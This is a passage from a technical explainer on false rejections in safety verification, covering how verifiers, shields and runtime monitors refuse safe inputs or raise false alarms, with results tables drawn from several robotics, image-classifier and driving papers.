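On a simulated robot arm, by contrast, the margin and the radius both grew. But the experiment defined a safe arm as one whose average reward stayed above a threshold, so better performance was safer by definition. With physical obstacles added, the radius shrank from 0.084 to 0.005 in the run described in the paper, and the reward stopped improving about halfway through. L was again an estimate, and the guarantee failed in one of five repetitions, where the verifier accepted six unsafe updates in 400 checks.

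The same paper applied chaining to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion weights. The training adjusted about 1.26 million added weights over 200 steps. The quick check accepted 158 steps (79%). The other 42 went to a safety test of ten adversarial prompts, passed it, and became the centres of new balls.

All 200 steps therefore went ahead, and 79% of them needed no safety test. Without that second test, the other 42 steps would have been false rejections by the ten-prompt standard. The steps were also small and followed one another closely, unlike the random updates, nearly all of which the gate had rejected.

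A second run with 50 prompts had a similar quick-acceptance rate, 75.5%, but 20 of the 49 models sent to the safety test failed it, and so did the final model. A process that starts with a safe model and admits only safe updates must end with a safe model, so either the starting model already failed the stricter test or the process admitted an unsafe update. The paper says the gate's guarantee holds whichever safety test is used, but at this scale the guarantee depends on an estimated L, and this run does not support it.

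### Bracketing the unknown

The robot experiments could measure false rejections because a simulator supplied the answer. Where no simulator can settle the matter, proofs and counterexamples still give limits. Every proposal with a proof is safe, so the proved share is a lower bound on the safe share. Every proposal with a valid counterexample is unsafe, so removing those leaves an upper bound. A gate that accepts only proved proposals can have made false rejections only in the gap between the two:

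highest possible false reject rate = unsettled share ÷ (proved share + unsettled share)

The lowest possible rate is zero, which would apply if every unsettled proposal were unsafe.

Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers that illustrate this. For each network, a leading verifier checked 10,000 test photographs, with 1,000 seconds for each. It had to establish whether the network labelled the photograph correctly and would still do so after any change to its pixels up to a given size. A change of 2/255 means two steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

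| Photographs and permitted change | Network | Proved | Timed out | Upper bound on safe share | Highest possible false reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% | 4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% | 8% |
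| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% | 12% |

In the first two rows, the standard network has more proved photographs, so a gate would favour it. But the wide network has so many timeouts that it could be more robust. The verifier hasn't yet determined which network is better, and the "proved" column alone doesn't show this.

Closing the gap takes a lot of computing time. Across the six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 questions timed out after 1,000 seconds each, using almost 35 days of computing without producing an answer.

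The same method applies to the controllers. CORA attempted 23 problems, proved 13 as stated, and found violations in seven. The remaining three were the double pendulum, the docking spacecraft and the cart with its pole, for which it proved only the smaller starting set. Other tools proved the double pendulum safe. CORA therefore made at least one false rejection among 14 safe cases, and at most three among 16, so its false reject rate on this set was between 7% and 19%. Without the other tools' proof, the lower limit would have been zero.

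### Measuring the safe region

Counting works for a list of photographs but is less useful for a continuous range of inputs. A counterexample in such a range is a single point, so removing it doesn't reduce the volume. To put upper and lower bounds on the size of a region, a tool has to identify whole areas as safe or unsafe.

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) presents a fast way to do this approximately. The program draws 3,500 random inputs from a box and runs the network on each. If the outputs are all safe or all unsafe, it labels the box accordingly. If they are mixed, it cuts the box in half and repeats the test on both parts, until the boxes reach a minimum size. The boxes still unlabelled at the end are the unsettled gap.

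On a small network with two inputs, the program identified 78.5% of the input range as safe. An exact method gave 79.1%, so the program missed less than 1% of the safe region. The program took 0.4 seconds, while the exact method took 234 minutes. Computing the exact percentage belongs to a class of counting problems for which computer scientists expect no efficient general solution.

Sampling makes the program fast but not strictly sound, because it can miss a small unsafe patch. The program may therefore underestimate the range of outputs, whereas a conventional verifier overestimates it. If 0.5% of a box is unsafe, the chance that 3,500 random points all miss that part is 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 40 million. The overall guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, no more than 0.5% of any accepted box is unsafe. A designer who can't tolerate the remaining risk could use the program to find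 promising boxes and then use a sound verifier to prove them safe.

A map of safe regions can also let a gate accept safe behaviour that it would reject on a yes-or-no verdict. On one of the collision-avoidance networks, Marzari and colleagues labelled 97.5% of the inputs covered by a safety property as safe. The true figure, estimated from a million random samples, was about 99.3%. Because violations exist, a conventional verifier would correctly report that the property fails, and a gate that accepts or rejects whole networks would reject this one. If the gate instead decided input by input, it could let the network handle almost all of these inputs and use a fallback for the rest.

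### Recovering volume around a controller

A controller's safe region is the set of starting states from which it avoids unsafe states. Engineers also build shields from such sets. Computing one exactly becomes impractical beyond about five dimensions, so *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) starts from a neural network that scores each state for safety. The method accepts states that score above a threshold, then checks the accepted region by simulating the controller from millions of random states within it.

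An earlier method certified a region only if none of its simulated runs failed. In a problem with three cars that must avoid one another, a few badly scored states raised the threshold so far that only 56% of the state space was certified. Lin and Bansal allowed some failures in exchange for a weaker guarantee. The certified share rose to 81%, while the guaranteed safe fraction of the certified region fell from 99.999% to 99.974%.

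Nearly all of the extra 25 percentage points were safe states that the stricter method had refused, so its false reject rate was at least 31%. But the share of unsafe states that were permitted also rose, from 1 in 100,000 to 26 in 100,000, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a collision would cause.

Lin and Bansal then recovered more volume without weakening the guarantee. They retrained the scoring network on the outcomes of simulated runs, giving most weight to unsafe states that it had scored too highly. The controller itself stayed the same. At a guarantee of 99.99%, these were the certified shares:

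| Problem | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Three cars avoiding one another | 78.2% | 80.0% |
| Rocket landing | 33.4% | 36.6% |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 0% | 19% |

In the last problem, the original gate would have rejected every starting state, largely because of faults in the scores. An engineer might have wrongly concluded that the controller was too dangerous to use. Retraining showed that the controller could land safely from at least 19% of states, except for the 1 in 10,000 that the guarantee allows. The remaining 81% still includes both dangerous states and false rejections.

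### What competition results can settle

In the main track of this year's verification competition, the winner, α,β-CROWN, produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Another tool, n2v, found 88% as many counterexamples (1,045) but only 32% as many proofs (632). A gate using n2v would therefore have refused at least 1,350 of the cases that α,β-CROWN proved safe, a false reject rate of at least 68%. Some of those refusals came from benchmarks that n2v did not enter.

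The two columns together help bracket the safe share. Finding a counterexample takes only one bad input, whereas a proof has to cover every input. A modest tool may therefore give a good upper bound on the safe share, but a good lower bound needs a much stronger tool.

Counterexamples also need checking because computers round their calculations, so an input may break a safety rule in one program and narrowly satisfy it in another. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. The 2026 rules require the input to meet its constraints exactly. A counterexample whose output misses the violation threshold by at most 0.0001 still earns points, but it cannot overturn another tool's proof. In a bracket, these near misses should count as unsettled unless a proof exists.

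In one benchmark, the correct answers are known in advance. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 logical formulas, half with a solution and half without, and turned each into a network that is safe exactly when its formula has no solution. Any "unknown" result on the 50 safe networks is therefore a false rejection. These networks are artificial, however, so a verifier's false rejection rate on them may not carry over to controllers or image classifiers.

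Other benchmarks deliberately include hard cases. The organisers chose 60 of the 60,000 questions about photographs for the competition, and 18 of those (30%) had already timed out, compared with 5% of the original questions. Such a selection helps developers improve their tools, but its share of unknowns would greatly overstate how often a gate would time out on ordinary photographs.

The time limit matters as much as the choice of cases. In 2025, JuliaReach needed 40 minutes to prove the double-pendulum controller safe. Sasaki and colleagues report that it needed 14 minutes on the same hardware after its developers rewrote part of the software. A gate with a 20-minute limit would have rejected that controller in 2025 and accepted it in 2026.

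## Shields: needless interventions and getting stuck

A verifier checks a network once, before deployment, whereas a shield checks every action the network proposes. A single run can therefore include hundreds of checks, and each rejection changes the situation in which the network proposes its next action.

Two measures describe how much freedom a shield leaves the policy. Permissiveness is how many of the possible actions the shield allows in each state. Interference is how often the shield overrides the policy, usually given as a share of the actions the policy proposes. A shield can score badly on one and well on the other. For example, a shield that forbids nine in ten actions never interferes with a policy that always chooses an allowed one.

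*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* describes how to compute a shield with minimal interference, one that blocks an action only when no later choice could guarantee safety. The method treats control as a game in which the controller picks an action and an imaginary opponent then picks the worst result the model allows. It first marks every situation in which all the controller's actions could immediately break a safety rule. It then works backward, marking situations in which every action could lead to one already marked, until it finds no more. The shield blocks exactly the actions that could break a rule or lead to a marked situation.

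### A robot that could have stopped

What counts as minimal interference depends on the shield's model of the environment. For example, a warehouse robot is moving along a row of cells toward a wall, with eight free cells ahead. It is travelling at 3 cells per step and can change its speed by 1 at each step. The model allows for a slippery floor, so the robot may slide one extra cell on any step in which it moves.

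The policy proposes to hold the robot's speed for one more step. In the worst case, the robot slides and covers 4 cells, which leaves 4. Braking then takes 3 cells (2, then 1), or 5 (3, then 2) if the robot slides both times. Since 4 cells may not be enough, the shield blocks the proposal and makes the robot brake at once. This is minimal interference, because after another step at full speed the shield could no longer guarantee a stop.

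On a dry floor, the blocked action would have been harmless. The robot would have used 3 cells at full speed and 3 more while braking, and stopped with 2 cells to spare. Even if it slid at random on one step in 20, it would hit the wall only by sliding on all three moving steps, a 1 in 8,000 chance. Under a risk limit of 1 in 1,000, every such rejection is false. Fixing this requires a better model of the floor, since no change to the shield's logic would help.

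A model can also become too cautious as the machine changes. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, simulated a vehicle steering around ten obstacles. Their shield requires the gap to each obstacle to exceed the braking distance, which is

mass × (speed toward the obstacle)² ÷ (2 × braking force)

If the vehicle's real braking force doubles but the shield keeps the old figure, the shield reserves twice the braking distance the vehicle needs. When the researchers updated the shield for stronger brakes, the vehicle reached its goal more often. With weaker brakes, the outdated shield allowed collisions. Updating it prevented them but made it intervene more.

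### Why the intervention rate is not a false reject rate

Stolz and colleagues define the intervention rate as the share of steps on which the policy proposes an action outside the safe set, across the states that the shielded system visits. That figure combines two quantities:

intervention rate = (unsafe share of proposals × share of unsafe proposals caught) + (safe share of proposals × false reject rate)

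Suppose 30% of a policy's proposals are unsafe, and a perfect shield blocks exactly those. The intervention rate is 30% and the false reject rate is zero. Now suppose only 1% of another policy's proposals are unsafe, and an over-strict shield blocks all of them along with 29.3% of the safe ones, which again gives an intervention rate of 30%.

How often a shield blocks actions can depend heavily on the agent's policy. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, tested shields on Markov decision processes, which model the probability of each result of each action. In their larger drone-delivery task, the same shield blocked 1% of actions by an agent trained to be timid, 24% by an agent acting at random, and 84% by a greedy agent trained without regard for safety.

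A high intervention rate doesn't always mean lost work either. In the vehicle simulation, the shield intervened more when the vehicle was lighter or had a stronger engine, but the vehicle reached its goal about as often as before, or more often.

To tell a strict shield from an unsafe policy, an evaluator needs a record of each intervention: the state, the action the policy proposed, the action that replaced it, and the rule or prediction behind the block. With a simulator, the evaluator can return to that state, try the blocked action and see what happens. Leaving the shield on afterward tests whether the situation was recoverable, and switching it off tests whether the policy would have avoided harm by itself. The evaluator should also run the policy with no shield at all to measure how often it fails.

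Evaluations need to count separate incidents as well as steps. If a robot proposes 15 actions a second, a shield can intervene 30 times during one two-second detour. If the detour was unnecessary, counting steps gives 30 false rejections that all have the same cause.

### Shields that permit a limited risk

If a policy already meets the risk limit without a shield, every intervention by the shield is needless by that standard, so the intervention rate alone gives the rate of needless interventions. This is true of six of Heck and colleagues' test conditions, shown below.

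The classical shield in the table allows no avoidable risk. Each of these tasks has a zero-risk course of action, so the shield blocks any action that would make zero risk impossible. The other two shields are newer and guarantee only that the risk stays within the limit. One takes the history of the run into account, and the other uses only the current state.

| Task and agent | Risk without a shield | Limit | Blocked by classical shield | Blocked by history-based shield | Blocked by current-state shield |
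|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, greedy | 12.5% | 20% | 98.0% | 3.2% | 26.5% |
| Slippery corridor, timid | 12.5% | 20% | 98.0% | 0.3% | 7.5% |
| Small drone delivery, timid | 1.4% | 5% | 44.6% | 14.5% | 44.6% |
| Large drone delivery, timid | 1.6% | 5% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Power management, timid | 6.3% | 20% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Power management, random | 13.1% | 20% | 20.2% | 15.9% | 0% |

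In the corridor, the classical shield overrode 98% of actions by agents that would have stayed within the limit without it. The history-based shield removed nearly all of these overrides and kept the guarantee. On the small drone task it still blocked about one action in seven, and on power management the simpler current-state shield did better.

Heck and colleagues prove with a small example that some needless blocking is unavoidable. A robot enters one of two rooms, each with probability one half. Each room offers a safe action and an action that always ends in disaster. The limit on the probability of disaster is 50%.

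A policy that takes the disastrous action in only one of the two rooms meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always ends in disaster. The shield observes only the room the robot enters, so it can't distinguish these policies. To stop the policy that always ends in disaster, it has to block the disastrous action in at least one room, which interferes with an acceptable policy. The same conflict can arise for any limit strictly between 0 and 100%. With a limit of zero, the conflict disappears, and the classical shield guarantees safety without interfering with any safe policy.

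A designer therefore has to choose which acceptable policies to leave alone. The history-based shield selects them using a log of past behaviour. It starts from the classical shield and goes through the logged choices one at a time, permitting each if the worst case under the resulting shield still meets the limit. The result depends on the order of the log, because permitting one choice can use up the risk available for another. In most of the tests, the share of permitted choices came close to its maximum after 40,000 steps.

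A version that learns during operation needs no log, and in the six conditions above it blocked at most about 4.5 percentage points more actions. It blocks each new risky choice the first time it comes up and can permit it no earlier than the next run. Heck and colleagues show that updating the shield in the middle of a run could permit an unsafe policy.

### When no action is left

A shield that can't observe the true state may also find no action it can approve. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) studies systems that perceive the world through an error-prone neural network. It classifies a run as failed if it reaches an unsafe state, stuck if the shield blocks every action, and safe if neither happens before the time limit.

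The shields have a model of how actions change the world, but they have to estimate the current state. Most keep a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and update it after every action and observation. They allow an action only if the probability that it is acceptable reaches a threshold. The researchers estimated the network's error rates from labelled examples, with a 95% confidence interval for each. Because of this uncertainty, the more cautious shields keep a range of beliefs and use the worst case in it.

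Scarbro and Mangal give an example with two possible states. The shield puts the probability of the first at between 40% and 60%. The network then reports a label that it produces 70–90% of the time in the first state and 20–40% of the time in the second. The updated probability of the first state is

- at least 0.4 × 0.7 ÷ (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 54%
- at most 0.6 × 0.9 ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 87%

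If an action is safe only in the first state and the threshold is 60%, the shield blocks it, even though the true probability that it is safe could be as high as 87%. More labelled examples would narrow the intervals and might lead the shield to allow the action.

Over a longer run, computing the exact range becomes impractical because the extreme cases multiply at each step. Two shields therefore approximate it. The envelope shield over-approximates the range by keeping an upper and a lower limit on the probability of each state. Together, these limits cover every possible belief and some impossible ones. The sampling shield under-approximates the range by tracking 500 possible beliefs, so it can miss the worst one. A simpler single-belief shield uses the best estimate of each error rate instead of its interval. The simplest shield uses only the latest observation.

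For each task, the researchers trained one controller without a shield. During testing, whenever a shield blocked the controller's action, the system took a random permitted action instead. They tried nine thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and ran each setting 200 times. The table shows selected results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Task | Shield and threshold | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
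| Aircraft taxiing | envelope, 0.90 | 25.5% (20–32) | 21.5% (16–28) | 53% (46–60) |
| Aircraft taxiing | sampling, 0.95 | 26.5% (21–33) | 26.5% (21–33) | 47% (40–54) |
| Aircraft taxiing | single belief, 0.95 | 35.5% (29–43) | 15.5% (11–21) | 49% (42–56) |
| Obstacle grid | envelope, 0.95 | 5.5% (3–10) | 80.5% (74–86) | 14% (10–20) |
| Obstacle grid | sampling, 0.95 | 8.5% (5–13) | 86% (80–90) | 5.5% (3–10) |
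| Obstacle grid | single belief, 0.95 | 16% (11–22) | 52.5% (45–60) | 31.5% (25–38) |
| Refuel | single belief, 0.90 | 0% (0–2) | 84% (78–89) | 16% (11–22) |
| Refuel | single belief, 0.50 | 0.5% (0–3) | 37.5% (31–45) | 62% (55–69) |
| Refuel | latest observation only, 0.50 | 3% (1–6) | 0% (0–2) | 97% (94–99) |

In the Refuel task, an agent must cross a grid without hitting obstacles or running out of fuel. The researchers removed the direct signals of crashes and an empty tank, so the shield has to infer both dangers from history. The strict single-belief shield had no failures in 200 runs, but most runs got stuck (about 79% according to the paper's discussion, 84% according to its results table). The settings that never got stuck failed in 3–4.5% of runs according to the discussion. The table lists 3%, or 2% when the researchers chose the perception errors to cause as many failures as possible.

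Most of the stuck runs were avoidable. The strict system gets stuck in 84 of every hundred runs. If the permissive system fails in 3 of every hundred, it would have completed at least 81 of those 84 safely. Whether that justifies the extra failures depends on how bad a failure is and on what the agent can fall back on when it gets stuck. To credit the permissive shield with the safe runs, we would also need to know how often the controller fails with no shield.

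On the obstacle grid, the envelope shield had clearly fewer failures than the single-belief shield, but it completed fewer than half as many runs safely. The evidence that over-approximation fails less often than sampling is weaker, because their failure-rate intervals overlap on both tasks. Choosing the best threshold after seeing the results also makes each shield look better than it is. In the taxiing task, the envelope shield failed in 43.5% of runs at a threshold of 0.85, 25.5% at 0.90 and 34% at 0.95, and part of that variation is probably chance.

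Scarbro and Mangal also measured how much caution the envelope adds. Over 200 taxiing runs, its worst-case probability for an action averaged about 0.05 below the sampling shield's. The exact value lies between the two, so over-approximating lowers the probability by at most about 0.05 on average. With a threshold of 0.90, a reduction of that size could take an action from an exact probability of 0.93 to 0.88, and the shield would block it. The envelope also took 83 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.009 milliseconds for the single belief, and the researchers could not run it on Refuel.

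The main cause of stuck runs was ambiguous perception. In a fourth task, balancing a pole on a cart, the observation almost identified the state. Every shield the researchers could run on that task completed at least 97% of runs safely, and no runs got stuck. The obstacle grid, by contrast, has 50 states and only three possible observations. An older kind of shield, which tracks the possible states but not their probabilities, got stuck in 99% of runs there and in 91% of taxiing runs. It gives a state with a probability of one in 10,000 the same weight as one with a probability of one half.

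Even the strict settings guarantee little safety. In these tasks, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is the threshold raised to the power of the number of steps. At a threshold of 0.90 over 20 steps, the guarantee is 0.90²⁰, or 12%, although the taxiing system avoided failure in 74.5% of runs. A 90% guarantee over 20 steps would need a threshold of about 0.995, higher than any the researchers tested.

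### What happens after an override

Even a correct override can spoil the rest of a task. A policy trained on human demonstrations learns what to do in the situations the demonstrators encountered. When a shield pushes the robot off its usual path, the policy may receive observations unlike those in its training data, and its next proposals become unreliable.

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this on a real robot arm. They tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer. In every test, an obstacle blocked the direct path. The safety filter located the obstacle with a camera, modelled it and the robot's hand as ellipsoids, and changed each command only as much as needed to keep the two apart.

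The researchers trained each model on 200 demonstrations per task. The ordinary set repeated the direct path. A second set included curved and sideways routes with no obstacle in the way, and a third showed several ways around an obstacle. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the robot finished the task.

| Model and task | No filter, ordinary training | Filter, ordinary training | Filter, varied routes | Filter, routes around obstacles |
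|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Every run without the filter hit the obstacle, and no run with it did. With the filter, π0.5's completed runs fell from six of 20 to one on one task and from nine of 20 to one on the other. GR00T N1.5 completed fewer runs with the filter on the drawer task but not on the sponge task, so the size of the effect depends on the model as well as the filter.

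These overrides prevented real collisions, so the lost work is not evidence of false rejection. But a needless override can displace a robot in the same way, and the robot may then fail the whole task instead of losing one action. From its new position, its policy may also start proposing dangerous actions, which the shield correctly blocks. An evaluator who judges each step separately would then count one false rejection followed by many correct ones, and would miss that the first caused the rest.

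The results also suggest a remedy that leaves the shield unchanged, which is to train the policy on more varied demonstrations. After training on 100 demonstrations of ways around an obstacle in the sponge task and 100 ordinary demonstrations of the drawer task, π0.5 closed the drawer in 65% of runs, compared with 5% after ordinary training alone. The shield was still needed, because without it the retrained π0.5 policies avoided collisions in only 65–80% of sponge runs with familiar obstacles and 35–50% with unfamiliar ones.

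Another approach is to train the policy with the shield in place. Stolz and colleagues did this, and when they later changed the vehicle and updated the shield, further training made little difference in many cases. They attribute this partly to how simple their simulated vehicle was.

### Limiting caution to where the danger is uncertain

Training can also make a policy too cautious. Some methods use a safety critic, a second network that predicts how much harm an action will eventually cause. Designers often bias its predictions upward because underestimating harm is dangerous. If they do this across all states and actions, the critic overestimates the harm of safe actions too, and the policy learns to avoid them.

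In *Safe But Not Sorry* (AAMAS 2026), Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues add more caution for examples where the critic's predictions are more uncertain, and double the amount if the predicted harm is above average. They measure uncertainty by estimating how strongly a small change to an example would alter the critic. They also correct the most uncertain predictions using similar examples with less uncertain predictions.

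The method caused less harm than a uniformly cautious critic in five of six simulated tasks and earned more reward in four. In a task where a car navigates hazards to press buttons, reward rose from 6.45 to 7.69 and the harm score fell from 6.49 to 6.32. In an easier version of that task, reward rose from 5.48 to 6.38, but harm also rose, from 5.57 to 6.01. Many of the differences are small compared with the reported variation.

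The paper's headline result, a reduction of about 40% in safety violations, is relative to an agent with no safety critic. Comparing the method with the uniformly cautious critic better tests whether it reduces over-conservatism, and the gains in that comparison are mixed. The critic shapes a policy during training and does not block actions in operation, so these results don't measure false rejections by a shield.

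### Waiting until the pilot should have acted

The US Air Force made avoiding needless interventions a design requirement for its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Before the system was used in the fleet, *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) reported that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground was still the Air Force's leading cause of aircraft loss, after a decade of work on warning technology. The paper identified excessive nuisance warnings as that technology's main limitation, because pilots soon learned to ignore them.

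*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) describes Auto GCAS as a system that takes control, flies the aircraft out of danger and then hands control back. The system is, in effect, a shield around a human pilot.

The FAA VAIL project's *gcas introduction* ranks the requirements for a ground collision avoidance system. The first is "Do No Harm", which means the system must not make safety worse. For example, if it can't verify that the sensors are reporting the aircraft's orientation correctly, it switches itself off so that it doesn't steer a healthy aircraft into the ground. The second is "Do Not Interfere", which means it must stay inactive unless a collision is imminent.

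Auto GCAS intervenes only when it can establish danger, unlike a conservative gate, which rejects whenever it can't establish safety. This design makes sense because the pilot is normally competent and a mistaken takeover near the ground could itself be fatal. But it also allows some false acceptances, because a sensor fault leaves the pilot unprotected.

Timing helps the system avoid needless takeovers. Aviation Today (2018) reports that it acts only after an alert pilot would have reacted, and cites a figure of 1.5 seconds from extensive testing. In an invented example of 1,000 steep dives toward the ground, one pilot has lost consciousness and the other 999 intend to pull up. A system that takes over before any of them pull up makes 999 needless interventions, but if it waits until 998 have pulled up, it takes over in only two dives, one of them needlessly.

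The aircraft can lose height while the system waits, so waiting works only if the system can still recover the aircraft at the last safe moment. That requires accurate terrain data and a dependable escape manoeuvre. The Dutch aerospace centre NLR traces the technology to an experimental F-16 of the mid-1980s, which worked but came before data storage was good enough for operational aircraft. The technology reached much of the fighter fleet nearly 30 years after it was developed.

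Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025) argue in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* that earlier research had not sufficiently addressed the nuisance requirement, and they propose a controller that adjusts its safety boundary to the flight conditions. Designers of shields for neural policies face an additional difficulty, because a policy that hasn't braked yet may be about to brake or may have missed the obstacle. To use the same waiting strategy, they would first need to measure when the policy normally reacts and how reliably.

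## Runtime monitors and anomaly detectors: how false alarms add up

A runtime monitor may check a system ten times a second or more, and one alarm is often enough to stop the system. Even a tiny false alarm rate per check can therefore mean that most safe runs are stopped needlessly.

### From a score to an alarm

A typical monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold. The score might measure, for example, how much a robot's recent movements differ from those in successful runs. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026), on monitoring robots that run on vision-language-action models, defines the detection time as the time of the first alarm. It counts a successful run as a false positive if an alarm occurs at any point during the run.

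Other papers count differently, and "false alarm rate" can mean any of these quantities:

- **Per frame:** the share of safe moments at which the score exceeds the threshold.
- **Per episode:** the share of safe runs that contain at least one alarm.
- **Per operating hour:** the number of false alarms in an hour of use. This is a count, not a percentage.

Suppose a monitor has a per-frame rate of a, an episode has T frames, and the frames are independent, meaning that an error on one frame makes an error on another no more or less likely. The chance of no false alarm is 1 − a on one frame and (1 − a)^T on all of them, so

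share of safe episodes with a false alarm = 1 − (1 − a)^T

At a false alarm rate of 1% per frame, the chance that a safe episode of 220 frames has no false alarm is 0.99²²⁰, or about 0.11, so about 89% of safe episodes contain at least one. The table gives other values for episodes of the same length, recorded at ten frames a second.

| Safe frames with a false alarm | Safe episodes with at least one | Flagged frames per hour |
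|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% | 3.6 |
| 0.1% | 20% | 36 |
| 1% | 89% | 360 |

To interrupt only 5% of safe episodes, the monitor would need a per-frame rate of about 0.023%, or one frame in 4,300.

Episode length can also make a monitor look better than it is. In the robot data behind *RESCUE* (2026), all 262 failed runs lasted the full 220 steps because the robot ran out of time. A monitor that counted the steps since the robot last made progress had an AUROC of 0.979, close to perfect, but that score mostly reflected the difference between long and short runs. After controlling for how much of each run the monitor had seen, the AUROC fell to 0.637, where 0.5 is chance.

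### When neighbouring frames agree

Frames are rarely independent. If a monitor mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, it will probably make the same mistake a tenth of a second later. In the extreme case, every frame in an episode gets the same result, and the per-episode false alarm rate is no higher than the per-frame rate.

Real monitors usually fall in between. Suppose false alarms come in bursts of ten frames. A per-frame rate of 1% then gives one burst per 1,000 frames on average, and about 20% of safe 220-frame episodes contain one. The same 1% rate can therefore end 1%, 20% or 89% of safe episodes in a false alarm, depending on how the errors cluster.

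*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) presents a model that predicts, every quarter of a second, whether a driver-assistance system is about to disengage as the car closes in on the vehicle ahead. At one threshold, the model raised a false alarm in 5.3% of these intervals and in 10.0% of windows lasting up to three seconds. If false alarms had been independent across intervals, the model would have raised one in 39% to 48% of windows, depending on the number of intervals per window.

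The researchers also set a stricter threshold by aiming for false alarms in 5% of windows instead of 5% of intervals. The measured rate was again 5.3%, but per window, and the share of disengagements detected fell from 57% to 48%. A reader who overlooked the change of unit would wrongly conclude that the first threshold was simply better, since it detected more disengagements at the same false alarm rate.

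Designers can prevent false alarms from brief errors by requiring the score to stay high. The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) raises an alarm only after a fixed number of consecutive frames above the threshold. If each frame of a safe 220-frame episode independently had a 1% chance of wrongly exceeding the threshold, requiring two such frames in a row would cut the chance of a false alarm during the episode from 89% to about 2%. If the errors came in bursts of ten frames, the same rule would prevent almost none of the false alarms.

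*LSRE* (2025) reports that a filter of this general kind reduced the share of frames with a false alarm from 8.29% to 0.98% in 30 minutes of normal simulated driving, or from about 149 seconds of false alarms to 18. Most of the original false alarms were therefore probably brief. Waiting for confirmation also delays correct alarms, which matters when the system has little time to react.

A monitor can also limit the per-episode false alarm rate directly, without assuming independence. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a learned safety certificate, a function that guarantees a certain level of safety as long as its value does not tend to rise. The monitor starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it at each step by a factor that averages at most 1 while the certificate is valid. The chance that such a total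 ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, so setting the alarm at 20 causes false alarms in at most 5% of episodes, however long they last. An alarm is evidence that the certificate is invalid and does not predict imminent danger.

### Counting false alarms by the hour

The person who has to respond to alarms usually needs to know how many interruptions to expect in an hour or a shift. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) converted per-frame false alarm rates into hourly counts for detectors of unusual events in surveillance video. At ten frames a second and the threshold that caught 90% of anomalous frames, the median across all tests was about 31,931 false alarms per hour.

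At 10 frames per second, an hour contains 36,000 frames, so the typical detector's 31,931 false alarms per hour amount to about 89% of normal frames. A guard would experience these as an almost continuous alarm rather than as separate incidents. Most of the tests used footage from a different dataset than the detector's examples of normal behaviour. Even when both came from the same dataset, the median was 26,406 false alarms per hour, or 73% of frames.

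The monitor in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether a self-driving system's planned path would hit another road user. The paper treats consecutive alarms as one event, to count interruptions instead of frames. An event is a false alarm if no such collision appears in the plans during the alarm or the next three seconds.

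At one false alarm every two minutes, the better of the two monitors detected between 34% and 54% of collision episodes, depending on the planning software. At one every 30 seconds, it detected 71–84%. The task was unusual because the software's plans entered a new collision episode every 26–45 seconds. The test used recorded drives, so the planned collisions never took place. It also covered only 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure a rate such as one false alarm per hour.

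*BATON* (2026) had enough test driving, 16–17 hours, to measure false alarms per hour for models that predict when control will pass between a driver and an automated system. At one false alarm per hour, models built from decision trees caught about 28% of these transitions in one test condition and only 4–7% in another.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Alarm counts don't show how much harm a monitor prevents or how much work it stops. Guerin and colleagues therefore compare the same system with and without its monitor. They score what follows each of the network's predictions in two ways: a safety return, which is lower when harm follows, and a mission return, which is higher when the system gets more work done. From these they define three measures:

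- **Safety gain:** the average increase in the safety return when the system uses the monitor.
- **Residual hazard:** how far the monitored system's average safety return falls short of what a network that made no mistakes would achieve.
- **Availability cost:** the average decrease in the mission return when the system uses the monitor.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor. Dividing the safety gain by that total gives the share of the hazard that the monitor removed.

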